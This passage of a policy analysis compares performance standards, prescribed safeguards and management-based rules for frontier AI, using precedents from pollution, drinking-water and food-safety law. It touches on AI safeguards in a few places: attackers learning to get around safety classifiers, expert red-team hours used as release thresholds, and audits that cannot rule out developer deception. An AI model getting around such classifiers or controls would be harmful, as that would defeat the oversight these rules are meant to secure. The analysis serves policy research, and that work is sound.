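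The D.C. Circuit considered emission rules for boilers in *American Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2016), usually cited as *U.S. Sugar v. EPA*. The EPA had set numerical limits for many boilers in normal operation. For startup and shutdown, it instead required operators to follow the manufacturer's recommended procedures for keeping those periods brief. The EPA explained that the periods were too short, and the physical conditions unsuitable, for the required tests. In a later case, the D.C. Circuit (2018) upheld startup and shutdown rules for boilers because they reasonably approximated what the best-performing boilers could achieve.

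Industry groups also wanted a work practice standard for malfunctions, but in 2016 the court refused to require one. Boiler malfunctions range from minor defects to explosions, and the judges thought a rule covering them all would probably be "hopelessly generic". A prescribed procedure works for startup because startup is routine and operators know what it involves.

The same decision covered cyclonic burn barrels, a type of waste burner. The EPA had left them unregulated, arguing that it knew little about them and that testing them was difficult, if not impossible. The court replied that the EPA had the power to demand data from owners and had cited no evidence that a limit was infeasible. The ruling came under the Act's section on incinerators, which has no exception for work practices, so it does not interpret section 112(h). It does show that the court had little patience with an agency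 that had not collected evidence it could have obtained.

Judges have been similarly strict about proxy measures. The EPA limited carbon monoxide from boilers as a proxy for hazardous organic pollutants, since incomplete combustion produces both. In 2013 it set a limit of 130 parts per million for some boilers, reasoning that cutting carbon monoxide further would not reduce the organic pollutants. In the same 2018 case, *Sierra Club v EPA*, the D.C. Circuit agreed in principle that a firm need not reduce a proxy further once the pollutants it represents are as low as they can go. But the court sent the limits back to the EPA because the agency's evidence did not establish that 130 parts per million was that point.

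### Cryptosporidium: a required removal instead of a level

Drinking water regulators normally set a maximum level for each contaminant. Under section 1412(b)(7)(A) of the Safe Drinking Water Act, the EPA may instead require a treatment if it finds it "not economically or technologically feasible to ascertain the level of the contaminant". The treatment must prevent harm to health as far as feasible. A supplier may use a different treatment if it shows that the alternative lowers the contaminant at least as efficiently.

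The best-developed example is Cryptosporidium, a parasite that causes severe diarrhoea and can kill people with weak immune systems. It spreads as oocysts, microscopic capsules that survive ordinary chlorination. In 1993 it made about 400,000 people ill in Milwaukee. Very few oocysts can infect someone, so water can be unsafe at concentrations far below what a laboratory can reliably detect.

Suppose a river contains one oocyst per litre and a treatment plant removes 99.999% of them. The treated water then contains one per 100,000 litres. In a city of a million people who each drink a litre a day, about ten people a day would still swallow one. A laboratory that filters 10-litre samples and recovers 40% of the oocysts in them would find one oocyst in every 25,000 samples or so. By the zero-failure bound, it would have to filter about 750,000 litres without a detection to show with 95% confidence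 that the level was no higher. Standard tests also do not show whether an oocyst can still infect anyone.

In a 2006 rule, the EPA therefore told suppliers to measure the untreated water, where oocysts are much more common, and to treat it accordingly. Engineers express the effect of treatment as a log removal:

R = log₁₀(C_in / C_out)

Here C_in and C_out are the concentrations before and after treatment, so removing 99.9% is a 3-log removal. The table gives the requirements for plants that filter their water. The last column gives the calculated maximum that would remain in the treated water if the plant achieved the required removal.

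| Average oocysts per litre of untreated water | Total removal required | Most remaining after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.075 | Standard treatment, which the EPA credits with 99.9% | 1 per 13,000 litres |
| 0.075 to just under 1 | 99.99% | 1 per 10,000 litres |
| 1 to just under 3 | 99.999% | 1 per 33,000 litres |
| 3 or more | 99.9997% | No fixed maximum |

Suppliers can choose from a list of treatments that includes extra filters, ozone and ultraviolet light, and engineers can test what each one does. For a membrane filter, they can add oocyst-sized particles to the incoming water and count how many get through. If 10 million go in and 100 come out, the filter removes 99.999%. For ultraviolet light, laboratory studies established the dose that disables the parasite, and operators monitor the dose. Under the statute, this is a treatment technique, but it is close to a performance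 standard because the rule sets a result for the treatment step and lets suppliers choose the method.

Portland and New York City, which did not filter their main supplies, challenged parts of the rule, including a requirement to cover open reservoirs of treated water or treat the water leaving them. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *City of Portland v. EPA* (2007). The cities' objections to the EPA's cost-benefit analysis could not defeat the rule because Congress had barred the agency from using such an analysis to relax its requirements for Cryptosporidium.

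Portland later obtained an exemption on different grounds. After a year of intensive sampling found no oocysts in the city's untreated water, Oregon excused it in 2012 from treating for the parasite, on condition that it kept testing. In 2017 the tests began to detect low levels, and the state withdrew the exemption, so Portland had to plan a filtration plant. The arrangement worked because the city could measure parasite levels in its water and the state was willing to act on the results.

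### An accurate measurement of the wrong thing

In *Chrysler*, the judges objected to a crash dummy that could give inconsistent readings. A consistent test can also fail in court if it measures something other than what the statute regulates, as happened in *Supreme Beef v. USDA*, a 2001 decision by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) set a performance standard for Salmonella in ground beef. A plant failed if more than 5 of 53 samples contained the bacteria. A plant with the national average contamination rate of 7.5% would pass about 80% of the time. Supreme Beef, a Texas company that made ground beef from meat supplied by slaughterhouses, failed repeatedly. The USDA moved to withdraw its inspectors, without whom a meat plant cannot legally operate.

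The statute allowed the USDA to act against meat prepared in insanitary conditions that might have made it harmful. But the meat a grinder buys often already contains Salmonella, and the USDA did not test it on arrival. A plant could therefore pass or fail because of the meat it bought, however clean the plant was. The USDA argued that Salmonella was a good proxy for whether a plant was controlling pathogens in general. The judges disagreed and struck down the standard because, in their view, it regulated the raw materials a plant bought rather than the conditions inside it.

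Many AI companies are in a similar position to the beef grinder because they adapt open-weight models that others trained. Suppose Congress outlawed careless development practices and an agency enforced the law by limiting models' scores on a virology test. A company that adapted someone else's model for customer service might exceed the limit because of knowledge the model already had. The score would be accurate, but it would be weak evidence of how carefully the company had worked. If Congress had instead restricted the release of models with dangerous knowledge, the same test would measure what the law regulated.

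### The four showings, applied to frontier AI

Taken together, these provisions and cases suggest that an agency should show four things before it replaces a measured result with something else:

1. Researchers have tried to measure the result, or have seriously studied whether they could.
2. Measurement fails for a specific reason.
3. The substitute reduces the risk.
4. The agency has decided when it will reopen the question.

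No court has combined these into a single test, and no statute requires them for AI. But a court can strike down a federal rule if the agency overlooked an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicted its evidence. Courts would probably review an AI regulator's rules in a similar way.

An agency could easily show that measuring the rate of catastrophe itself is not feasible, because the zero-failure bound already rules out a direct count. It would be harder to show this for the intermediate steps, since Hong and colleagues did measure how much AI helped novices in a laboratory. If an agency declined to set a limit on practical help because no such figures existed for the latest models, it would repeat the EPA's mistake with the ceramics kilns. It should first run a trial, demand the developers' own results, or explain why neither is practicable. To demand those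 results, it would need a legal power to demand data, as the EPA has.

Congress tied the Clean Air Act exception to particular classes of sources, and the EPA applied it to particular periods of a boiler's operation. An AI agency should be just as specific about where measurement is not feasible. A finding that nobody can validate a test of whether a model helps people cause epidemics would not justify abandoning measurement for hacking, because cyberattacks are common enough to count. Measurement can be infeasible for practical reasons. Laboratory trials, for example, are too slow to be used in deciding whether a model may go on sale next month, although they could still inform a yearly review of the rules.

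Courts may also give less weight to the agency's opinion on feasibility than they once did. In 2016 the judges relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, as it did in section 112(h) by leaving feasibility to the "judgment of the Administrator", and an AI statute would benefit from similar wording.

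**Reduction in risk.** Frontier AI differs most from pollution in how well regulators can estimate the risk a method removes. Nobody can measure the oocysts in a glass of tap water, but engineers can measure how well a filter removes them. Researchers can likewise compare the dust from wet and dry asbestos. One critic who wanted the 1984 rule to be stricter argued that wetting could cut dust levels tenfold. In both cases the regulator knows roughly how much harm the method prevents, even though it cannot measure the final level.

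Testers can also measure what an AI safeguard does, but they cannot infer the reduction in harm from the result in the same way. A filter that removes 99.9% of oocysts cuts a drinker's exposure a thousandfold, but a classifier that blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests gives much weaker protection against someone who keeps trying, because attackers can learn from failed attempts and tell others how they got through.

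Researchers could narrow this gap with a trial that gives some novices a model with its safeguards and others the same model without them, then compares how much laboratory work each group completes. The result would be more comparable than a blocking rate to a measurement of what a water filter removes. The agency would have to state that the trial did not cover experts, or novices who copied a successful attack on the safeguards from the internet.

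An agency with no such evidence might require whatever the most careful developers already do. The EPA sets boiler standards in a similar way, but it identifies the best boilers by measuring their emissions, while an AI agency would have to rely largely on developers' reputations and paperwork. A rule that codified common practice might also change nothing, as with the kilns that already burned clean fuel. It could still be worthwhile if it stopped developers from dropping a safeguard under competitive pressure, but the agency would first need evidence that the safeguard worked.

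The court's reasoning about malfunctions is also a reason for caution about prescriptive rules for AI. A rule can prescribe a filter for known pathogens because its author knows what the filter has to catch. No comparable prescription exists for unforeseen misuse or unexpected model behavior. A rule broad enough to cover them would probably require developers only to be careful.

The Clean Air Act requires a return to numerical limits whenever they become feasible, but section 112(h) sets no date for checking whether they have. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires the EPA to review its standards at least every six years, which would be far too slow for AI. A better clause would name the evidence that should prompt a review. That evidence might be two successive laboratory trials in which the same test correctly predicted how much models helped, or a safeguard evaluation that gave similar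 results when different teams ran it. The prescribed safeguard should stay in force until its replacement is ready, because an automatic expiry date could leave no rule in place if the agency fell behind.

A right to use equivalent methods would matter more for AI than for pollution control because AI safeguards go out of date quickly. A developer could replace a required input filter once it had a safeguard that withstood the same attacks for at least as long. Congress could also let anyone propose an alternative, as it did in section 111(h), so that a company selling a better monitoring tool would not have to wait for a developer to apply.

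## Requiring developers to plan and manage their own risk controls

When an agency can't measure a result and doesn't know which safeguards to prescribe, it can still require each firm to work out what could go wrong, decide how to prevent it and keep records that an inspector can check. Many scholars favour this approach, called management-based regulation, under these conditions. Whether it would make frontier AI safer depends on how much an inspector can learn from a developer's plans and on who decides what level of risk is acceptable.

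### The management cycle

Food regulators have decades of experience with such rules. A US juice producer, for example, must list the hazards in its process, such as E. coli on fallen apples, and identify the steps where it can control them. It sets a limit for each step, perhaps heating the juice to 71°C for six seconds. Staff record the temperature and follow a written procedure when a batch falls short, and the company rechecks the plan every year. Managers in other industries call this loop "plan-do-check-act".

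An AI developer could go through the same cycle for the danger that its model helps someone make a virus.

1. Identify hazards. The developer lists the ways its model could contribute to an epidemic, including help for a novice and help for an expert. The regulator can compare the list with those of other developers and with incident reports, and ask about anything missing.
2. Set controls and limits. The developer decides to screen conversations with a classifier, and promises not to release a model if hired experts defeat its safeguards in under 200 hours. The regulator checks that each hazard has a control, that each limit is specific enough to fail, and that the developer has given reasons for it.
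3. Carry out the plan. The regulator checks that the classifier is running on all the conversations the plan covers. An inspector who compared plans with server logs might have noticed that Anthropic's classifiers were not screening its contractors' conversations.
4. Document it. The developer records its test results, its decisions and any exceptions it made. The regulator can pick a few releases and follow each from first test to final approval.
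5. Submit to an audit. An outsider examines the records, interviews staff and repeats some of the tests. The regulator checks that the auditor was independent and that the developer fixed what the auditor found.
6. Revise. The developer updates the plan after an incident, a failed audit or a large gain in capability. The regulator checks that the update happened, and asks why if any limit became looser.

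An inspector can check steps 3 to 6 without knowing how dangerous the model is. Steps 1 and 2 matter more for safety, and judging them takes nearly as much expertise as the developer has. A food inspector can compare a heating limit with laboratory data on how fast heat kills bacteria, but no comparable data show whether 200 hours is enough.

An outside reviewer can catch omissions in a developer's plan even without a measure of the overall risk. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian on a dark Arizona road. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but could not tell what she was. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), suggest that a reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

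### When this kind of rule fits

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sets out when regulators should require firms to plan and manage their own risk controls. Management-based regulation applies when a firm plans, design standards apply when it acts, and performance standards apply to the results. The best choice depends on whether the regulator can measure results and on how much the firms differ.

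| | Firms are much alike | Firms differ widely |
|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Performance or design standard | Performance standard |
| Results are hard to measure | Design standard | Management-based regulation |

When firms differ and nobody can measure their safety outcomes, a regulator has to rely on what each firm knows about its own operations. If firms are alike, the regulator can instead find out what works at one and prescribe it for all.

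The firm also needs a reason to use that knowledge well. Massachusetts requires factories that use toxic chemicals to plan how to use less of them, but does not require them to carry out the plans. This can work because chemicals cost money, so a manager who looks for waste may find ways to save. Coglianese and Lazer therefore see more need for enforcement where a firm's interests differ from the public's.

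A developer's financial interests diverge sharply from society's when the risk is catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, but the developer responsible could lose at most the $500 billion it is worth. A control that cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 is worth $500 million a year to society but only $50 million to the developer. If the control costs $100 million a year, the developer has no financial reason to buy it, however carefully it plans. A rule for frontier AI would therefore have to make developers carry out their plans, and someone else would have to check that the plans were demanding enough.

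Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, apply the framework to AI and conclude that the usual alternatives, design standards and performance standards, both fit badly. A design standard would require the regulator to know how to build the models, and even developers are often surprised by what their models can do. Coglianese and Crum accept performance standards for narrow uses, such as an AI system that controls a car's brakes, but think a general-purpose model has too many uses for them. For example, a restaurant might use a model to take orders and later let it answer questions about allergies, where a mistake could kill someone, and a test of how well it takes orders would not detect that danger.

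Coglianese and Crum's argument for management-based regulation is strongest for AI as a whole, which includes hiring software and cancer screening as well as chatbots. It is weaker for the handful of frontier developers, which train similar models and use similar safeguards. A design standard might suit them, according to Coglianese and Lazer's table. The better argument for management-based regulation here is that the technology changes quickly and nobody, including the developers, has established which safeguards are sufficient. Where a safeguard has been shown to be sufficient, a regulator could require it and leave the rest to the developer's plan. Coglianese and Crum allow for this, and give the example of requiring a chatbot to respond to a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line.

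### Regulating the company instead of the model

A management rule applies to a company's conduct, so it can cover dangers that no test of a single model would reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI law should target large developers rather than particular models or uses. They imagine a developer that has both a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model trained on such knowledge. Each might pass a test alone, but the two together could be dangerous. A thief could also steal a training method from a company whose released models were all harmless.

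Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks because the safety of an AI service, like that of a bank's product, depends on continuous monitoring and security. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also want a company's size to determine whether the law applies, and suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in late September 2024, would instead have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Earlier that month OpenAI had released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding, and the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that basing coverage on dangerous capabilities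 would be worse, because developers would then have a reason not to look for such capabilities.

A spending threshold is easy to check and spares small firms, but it would miss a small company that removed the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model. It also determines only which companies are regulated. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what those companies should have to do, and a legislature could combine their threshold with a performance standard, a design standard or a planning duty.

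### Evidence from pollution, food and oil

The best statistical evidence for management-based regulation comes from pollution control. During the 1990s, 14 US states required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) tracked toxic releases from about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes in those states with changes elsewhere. Plants subject to the laws cut their releases by roughly 30% relative to the others, but the difference was no longer detectable after about six years.

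That is a large reduction for laws that mostly required planning. The effect may have faded because plants made the cheap improvements first, or because planning became routine, and the data do not show which. The factories also reported their own releases, and only above certain thresholds, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from plants that dropped out of the figures. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also uses the different dates at which states adopted their programmes, and finds strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution.

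In food safety, Coglianese and Crum cite a study by Minor and Parrett that found fewer illnesses after the juice rule took effect. But that management rule also contains a performance standard, which requires producers to reduce the most important germ by 99.999%, so the study cannot show that planning alone would have worked. US meat plants had to adopt similar plans from 1998, under the same regulation that contained the Salmonella limit in *Supreme Beef*. Government surveillance found that Campylobacter infections fell by 27% and Salmonella infections by 15% between 1996 and 2001. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the decline came from the plans, the limit or better cooking.

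For its 2018 report on high-hazard industries, a National Academies committee examined how several countries regulate pipelines and offshore oil. It found that the rarity of catastrophic accidents makes rules of any type hard to evaluate. It rejected sweeping claims that one type of rule is better, and advised regulators to consider the hazard, the firms' abilities and their own capacity for enforcement.

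When major accidents are rare, it is hard to tell from accident records whether a safety rule works. Suppose an industry has one major accident per decade on average, and a new rule halves that rate. The chance of 20 years without an accident rises from 14% to 37%, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that the rule worked. A researcher who knew the old rate exactly would need about 200 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance.

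Smaller accidents are easier to count, but they can have different causes from major ones. On the day in 2010 when the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded and killed 11 people, visiting managers were aboard to celebrate seven years without a lost-time injury. The crew may have been good at preventing falls and crushed fingers, but that was not evidence they could control a blowout.

The pollution and food studies suggest only that required planning can reduce harm when firms have cheap improvements available and can see whether their changes are working. An AI developer can see whether it has reduced successful attacks on its classifier, but not whether it has reduced the risk of an epidemic.

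### Paperwork, self-set limits and missing benchmarks

Critics worry that firms will produce good documents without becoming safer. Coglianese and Crum concede that firms can "go through the motions", and they recommend continuing audits to prevent it. Bennear's fading effect and the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, whose writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, both fit this worry. An auditor who only reads files will not catch the problem, but one who interviews engineers and repeats tests has a better chance, particularly if the developer doesn't know in advance which tests will be repeated.

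Auditors can also give a high rating despite a danger they have observed. In July 2011 an auditor inspected Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, and gave it 96 points out of 100 and a rating of "superior". The audit noted that the farm washed its melons without disinfectant, contrary to federal advice. Within weeks, Listeria from those melons started an outbreak that killed 33 people. The farm was paying for the audit, which partly explains the result. The auditor was also scoring the farm against ordinary industry practice, and the federal advice was not binding.

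AI auditors would face the same difficulty whenever a developer sets its own limits. They could report whether a company had kept its promise to withstand 200 hours of attack, but not whether 200 hours was enough. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports questioned the company's conclusions, which shows that a capable outsider can criticise an argument without a benchmark. But another reviewer might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, so such reviews are a poor basis for a fine.

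On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals asked US Senate leaders to stop letting developers choose their own limits. In their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published, they urged Congress to let the government "set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" and to require independent audits. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They did not specify whether the standards should set the results developers must achieve or the safeguards they must use.

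ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would have developers keep writing safety frameworks but require each one to meet federal minimum standards. Each framework would have to explain how the developer tests for each danger, why those tests are sufficient, and at what thresholds the developer must respond. The plan would apply to companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

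ARI distinguishes compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework meets the federal standards. Private auditors could eventually do much of the compliance work, but under ARI's proposal, the government would never delegate adequacy assurance. Government teams would test models, and supervisors would examine each developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks.

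This is a good answer to the complaint that companies set their own limits. But the government would still need a basis for its minimum standards, and ARI proposes using industry practice, government analysis, independent research and the results of past examinations. Industry practice would be a weak basis, since Stelling and colleagues found that even a combination of the best existing frameworks would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. ARI also wants each round of standards to keep the public at least as safe as the last. That would prevent backsliding on visible commitments, such as the number of hours experts spend attacking a system. But it could also make it hard to drop a required test that turned out to be worthless, because a regulator that cannot measure safety would struggle to prove that the public was just as safe without the test.

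### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose instead that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules, inspect the company and enforce compliance. The regulators would compete for customers, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the required outcomes.

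Private regulators could pay high salaries and change their methods quickly, while elected governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable. Competition between regulators might also produce better tests. But companies would prefer a cheap and lenient regulator, so the scheme works only if the government can detect leniency. For self-driving cars, the government could compare crashes per million miles under different regulators and close down the worst regulators.

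For catastrophic risk, the proposal moves the measurement problem from companies to their regulators and makes it harder by dividing the data among them. Suppose five private regulators each oversee four of the 20 frontier models in the earlier example. After a decade without a catastrophe, each has a clean record of 40 model-years. By the zero-failure bound, this shows only that the yearly risk per model is below 7.5%, compared with 1.5% for all 20 models together. A careless regulator would most likely have the same record as a careful one.

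It would be more useful for the government to measure how well the private regulators find faults. It could give each regulator models with planted faults, as researchers could do to check a test, and require it to find 14 out of 14. This would be a performance standard for the regulators themselves, and the government could enforce it within months, but it would cover only faults that somebody had thought to plant.

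The scheme also needs a market of private verifiers, which does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from scratch. ARI would also start with government assessments, and would let private verifiers take on work only after an official had certified that enough of them were competent. Developers would then pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and a cap would limit the share of a verifier's income that could come from any one developer.

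### Audits and the White House deadline

Even an audit with a clear benchmark is limited by what the auditor is allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

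Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. So for now, even a thorough audit could not rule out that a developer had misled its auditor about something important. A law that requires audits should not treat a favourable report as proof of safety.

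Their other recommendations respond to familiar weaknesses in auditing. Conclusions should expire when a model or its safeguards change, since a report can become misleading within days. Standard terms should stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body like the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies should be able to revoke accreditation. They also want auditors to judge companies against regulations, industry best practice and the companies' own policies. At present, both the policies and the best practice come mostly from the companies themselves.

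The largest US developers will soon have external auditors anyway. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a self-regulatory framework built on independent audits and internal controls. The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's SI Force in December.

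By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. It must also announce how it will introduce controls that, among other things, keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

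These commitments cover most of the management cycle but do not involve a regulator. Each company will choose its own auditor and apply internal standards, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors could also be in place a month before the standards are, which could be useful because a good auditor could help identify gaps while a company is still writing its standards. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging its own advice, and the accord does not assign anyone outside the company to decide whether that advice was good enough.

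## Comparing the options under Circular A-4

A federal agency that wanted to replace the voluntary White House accord with a rule would have to publish its reasons for choosing one type of rule over another. A rule needs a full regulatory analysis if any one of its costs, benefits or transfers reaches $100 million a year, according to *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a set of questions and answers for federal agencies. Almost any serious rule for frontier AI would reach that figure.

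Agencies often compare options poorly. Montgomery and colleagues cite a review of federal regulations in which only 19% came with an analysis of a wide range of solutions or levels of stringency. An agency could also choose a performance standard simply because OMB prefers them. The 2003 wording now back in force calls performance standards "generally superior", so an agency that departs from it has to explain why. In The Regulatory Review's *OMB Should Promote Evidence-Based Regulatory Design* (2023), the law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Shelley Welton object even to the 2023 draft's milder "often superior". They find that claim astonishing, given how little evidence supports it, and want agencies to compare designs neutrally. Coglianese's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) likewise asks governments to analyse the full consequences of these standards and of the alternatives.

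### Five options and their costs

Suppose the agency compares five options. The first is a penalty for harm. The second is a performance standard, which here sets a limit on test results for the complete service. The third is a design standard, which prescribes safeguards such as a particular input filter and particular security measures. The fourth is a duty to manage risk. The fifth uses different types of rule for different parts of the danger.

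The yearly cost of each option to society is

T = C + A + pL,

where C is what developers spend to comply, A is the assurance cost, p is the yearly probability of a catastrophe under the rule, and L is the loss a catastrophe would cause. The last term, pL, is the expected remaining loss. C includes only spending that developers would not have done anyway. Fines do not appear in the formula because they move money from one party to another without undoing any harm.

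All the figures in this table are invented, and the assumed cost of a catastrophe is $1 trillion. That is the cost of 100,000 deaths if the agency values preventing each one at $10 million, a round figure in the range that US agencies use. The last column shows how far each option must lower p, compared with having no new rule, to justify its cost.

| Option | Compliance, $ million a year | Assurance, $ million a year | Total before losses | Cut in yearly probability needed |
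|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for harm | 100 | 10 | 110 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Limit on test results | 300 | 100 | 400 | 4.0 in 10,000 |
| Prescribed safeguards | 500 | 50 | 550 | 5.5 in 10,000 |
| Risk-management duty | 320 | 130 | 450 | 4.5 in 10,000 |
| Mixture | 380 | 120 | 500 | 5.0 in 10,000 |

The penalty is the cheapest option, but it may have little effect on p. Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* points out that a developer caught in a commercial or geopolitical race can break the rules and risk the consequences. Strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful, could also keep useful systems off the market, since nobody can predict in detail what an autonomous system will do and courts give no credit for the good it has done elsewhere. The same penalty could therefore fail to deter a desperate developer and still discourage a cautious one from releasing a useful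 system. Leicht would rather regulate inputs, such as the companies and their access to computing power, and accepts that some preventable scams and other crimes would follow. Accepting preventable harm may be reasonable for scams, but it is much harder to justify when the harm could be an epidemic.

### When the performance standard wins

Write P for the limit on test results and D for the prescribed safeguards. The performance standard has the lower total cost if

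C_P + A_P + p_P L < C_D + A_D + p_D L.

Let S be what developers save through flexibility (C_D − C_P), ΔA the extra assurance cost (A_P − A_D) and Δp the extra yearly probability of catastrophe (p_P − p_D). Rearranging gives

Δp < (S − ΔA) / L.

The brickworks and paper mill were a special case because both rules gave equally clean air, so Δp was zero. For the AI rule, flexibility saves $200 million a year and extra assurance costs $50 million, for a net saving of $150 million. Dividing that by the $1 trillion loss from a catastrophe gives 0.00015, so the performance standard is better only if it adds less than 1.5 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of catastrophe. If it added 3 in 10,000, the expected loss would rise by $300 million a year and society would be $150 million a year worse off.

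No agency could detect a difference that small by counting catastrophes. By the zero-failure bound, it would need 20,000 years without a catastrophe just to show that the probability under a single rule was below 1.5 in 10,000. If the true probabilities were 10 in 10,000 under the design standard and 11.5 in 10,000 under the performance standard, the agency would have to run each rule for about 750,000 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing models before release doesn't solve this problem, because nobody knows how to convert a test score into a probability of catastrophe.

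The result also depends heavily on the other inputs. This table shows the largest Δp at which the performance standard is still the better option, with the extra assurance cost fixed at $50 million.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Flexibility saves $100 million | Saves $200 million | Saves $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 5 in 10,000 | 15 in 10,000 | 45 in 10,000 |
| $1 trillion | 0.5 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 4.5 in 10,000 |
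| $10 trillion | 0.05 in 10,000 | 0.15 in 10,000 | 0.45 in 10,000 |

If the extra assurance cost more than flexibility saved, the figure would be negative, and the performance standard would be the better option only if it were safer. The state AI laws count $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. For a loss of that size, the performance standard in the main example would be the better option unless it raised the annual probability of catastrophe by 15 percentage points. An agency could therefore get almost any answer by choosing which catastrophe to analyse. It should instead list several sizes of catastrophe, multiply each loss by its own Δp, and compare the sum with the $150 million.

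### Break-even analysis

Under Circular A-4, an agency that cannot quantify a cost or benefit can work out how large it would have to be to change the decision, then judge whether it is likely to be that large. OMB calls this "threshold" or "break-even" analysis. The 1.5 in 10,000 is a break-even figure, as are those in the last column of the options table.

The method works best for deciding whether to regulate at all. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert estimated the yearly epidemic risk at 1.5%, or 0.4% with stronger protections, a reduction of 110 in 10,000. Achieving 5% of this reduction would justify even the most expensive of the five options. The stronger protections included DNA screening, which an AI rule would not provide, and the experts may be badly wrong. But the conclusion would hold even if their estimates were off by a large factor.

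Choosing between rules is much harder, since 1.5 in 10,000 is only 1.4% of the same reduction, and no survey can distinguish two rules that finely. The agency can get further by applying the break-even question to something testers can observe. The low end of the earlier three-step estimate of epidemic risk assumes that one group a year makes an attempt, with a 0.1% chance of success after decisive help. The performance standard would then have to raise the chance of decisive help by 15 percentage points to cancel its savings. At the high end, with ten groups and a 1% chance of success, a rise of 0.15 percentage points would be enough.

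A laboratory trial could compare people using models under each rule's protections. With about 75 people in each group, it would probably detect a rise in the completion rate from 5% to 20%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.15% would require about 340,000 people in each group. Such a trial could therefore settle the choice between the rules if attackers are few and usually fail, but not if they are many and capable.

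An agency that still cannot estimate Δp has a weaker case for prescribing safeguards than it might expect. Suppose it thinks Δp could lie anywhere from −5 to +5 in 10,000, with no reason to favour positive or negative values. The performance standard might then save society as much as $650 million a year or cost it as much as $350 million, with an average saving of $150 million. The positive and negative values of Δp average to zero, which leaves the cheaper rule ahead. The agency could give extra weight to the worst outcomes, but if it is equally ignorant about both rules, the worst outcome might occur under either.

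To depart from the preference, the agency needs a positive reason to think the performance standard is more dangerous. The most likely reason is that developers will tune models to the required test, or that the test will pass too many unsafe models. After the Volkswagen scandal, Coglianese (2015) concluded in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that performance-based regulation works only when regulators can be sure of how firms perform. That is a good argument against relying on a weak test, but it does not show that a prescribed safeguard would do better.

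### Prescribed safeguards have the same measurement problem

Both p_P and p_D are unknown, so an agency cannot show that a model is safe if it scores below 40% on a virology test or if it runs behind a required filter. Being unable to measure the outcome is therefore no more reason to abandon performance standards than to abandon design standards. If the agency prescribed the filter, it would give up $150 million a year in known savings for a reduction in risk that nobody has demonstrated.

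The lock-in that Montgomery and colleagues warn of can also make prescriptive rules worse over time. Suppose a required filter cuts the yearly probability of catastrophe by 5 in 10,000 in its first year, but its effect halves each year as attackers learn to get around it. Under a performance standard, developers keep updating their safeguards and maintain a cut of 3 in 10,000. The filter's cut has to average 4.5 in 10,000 to justify its extra cost.

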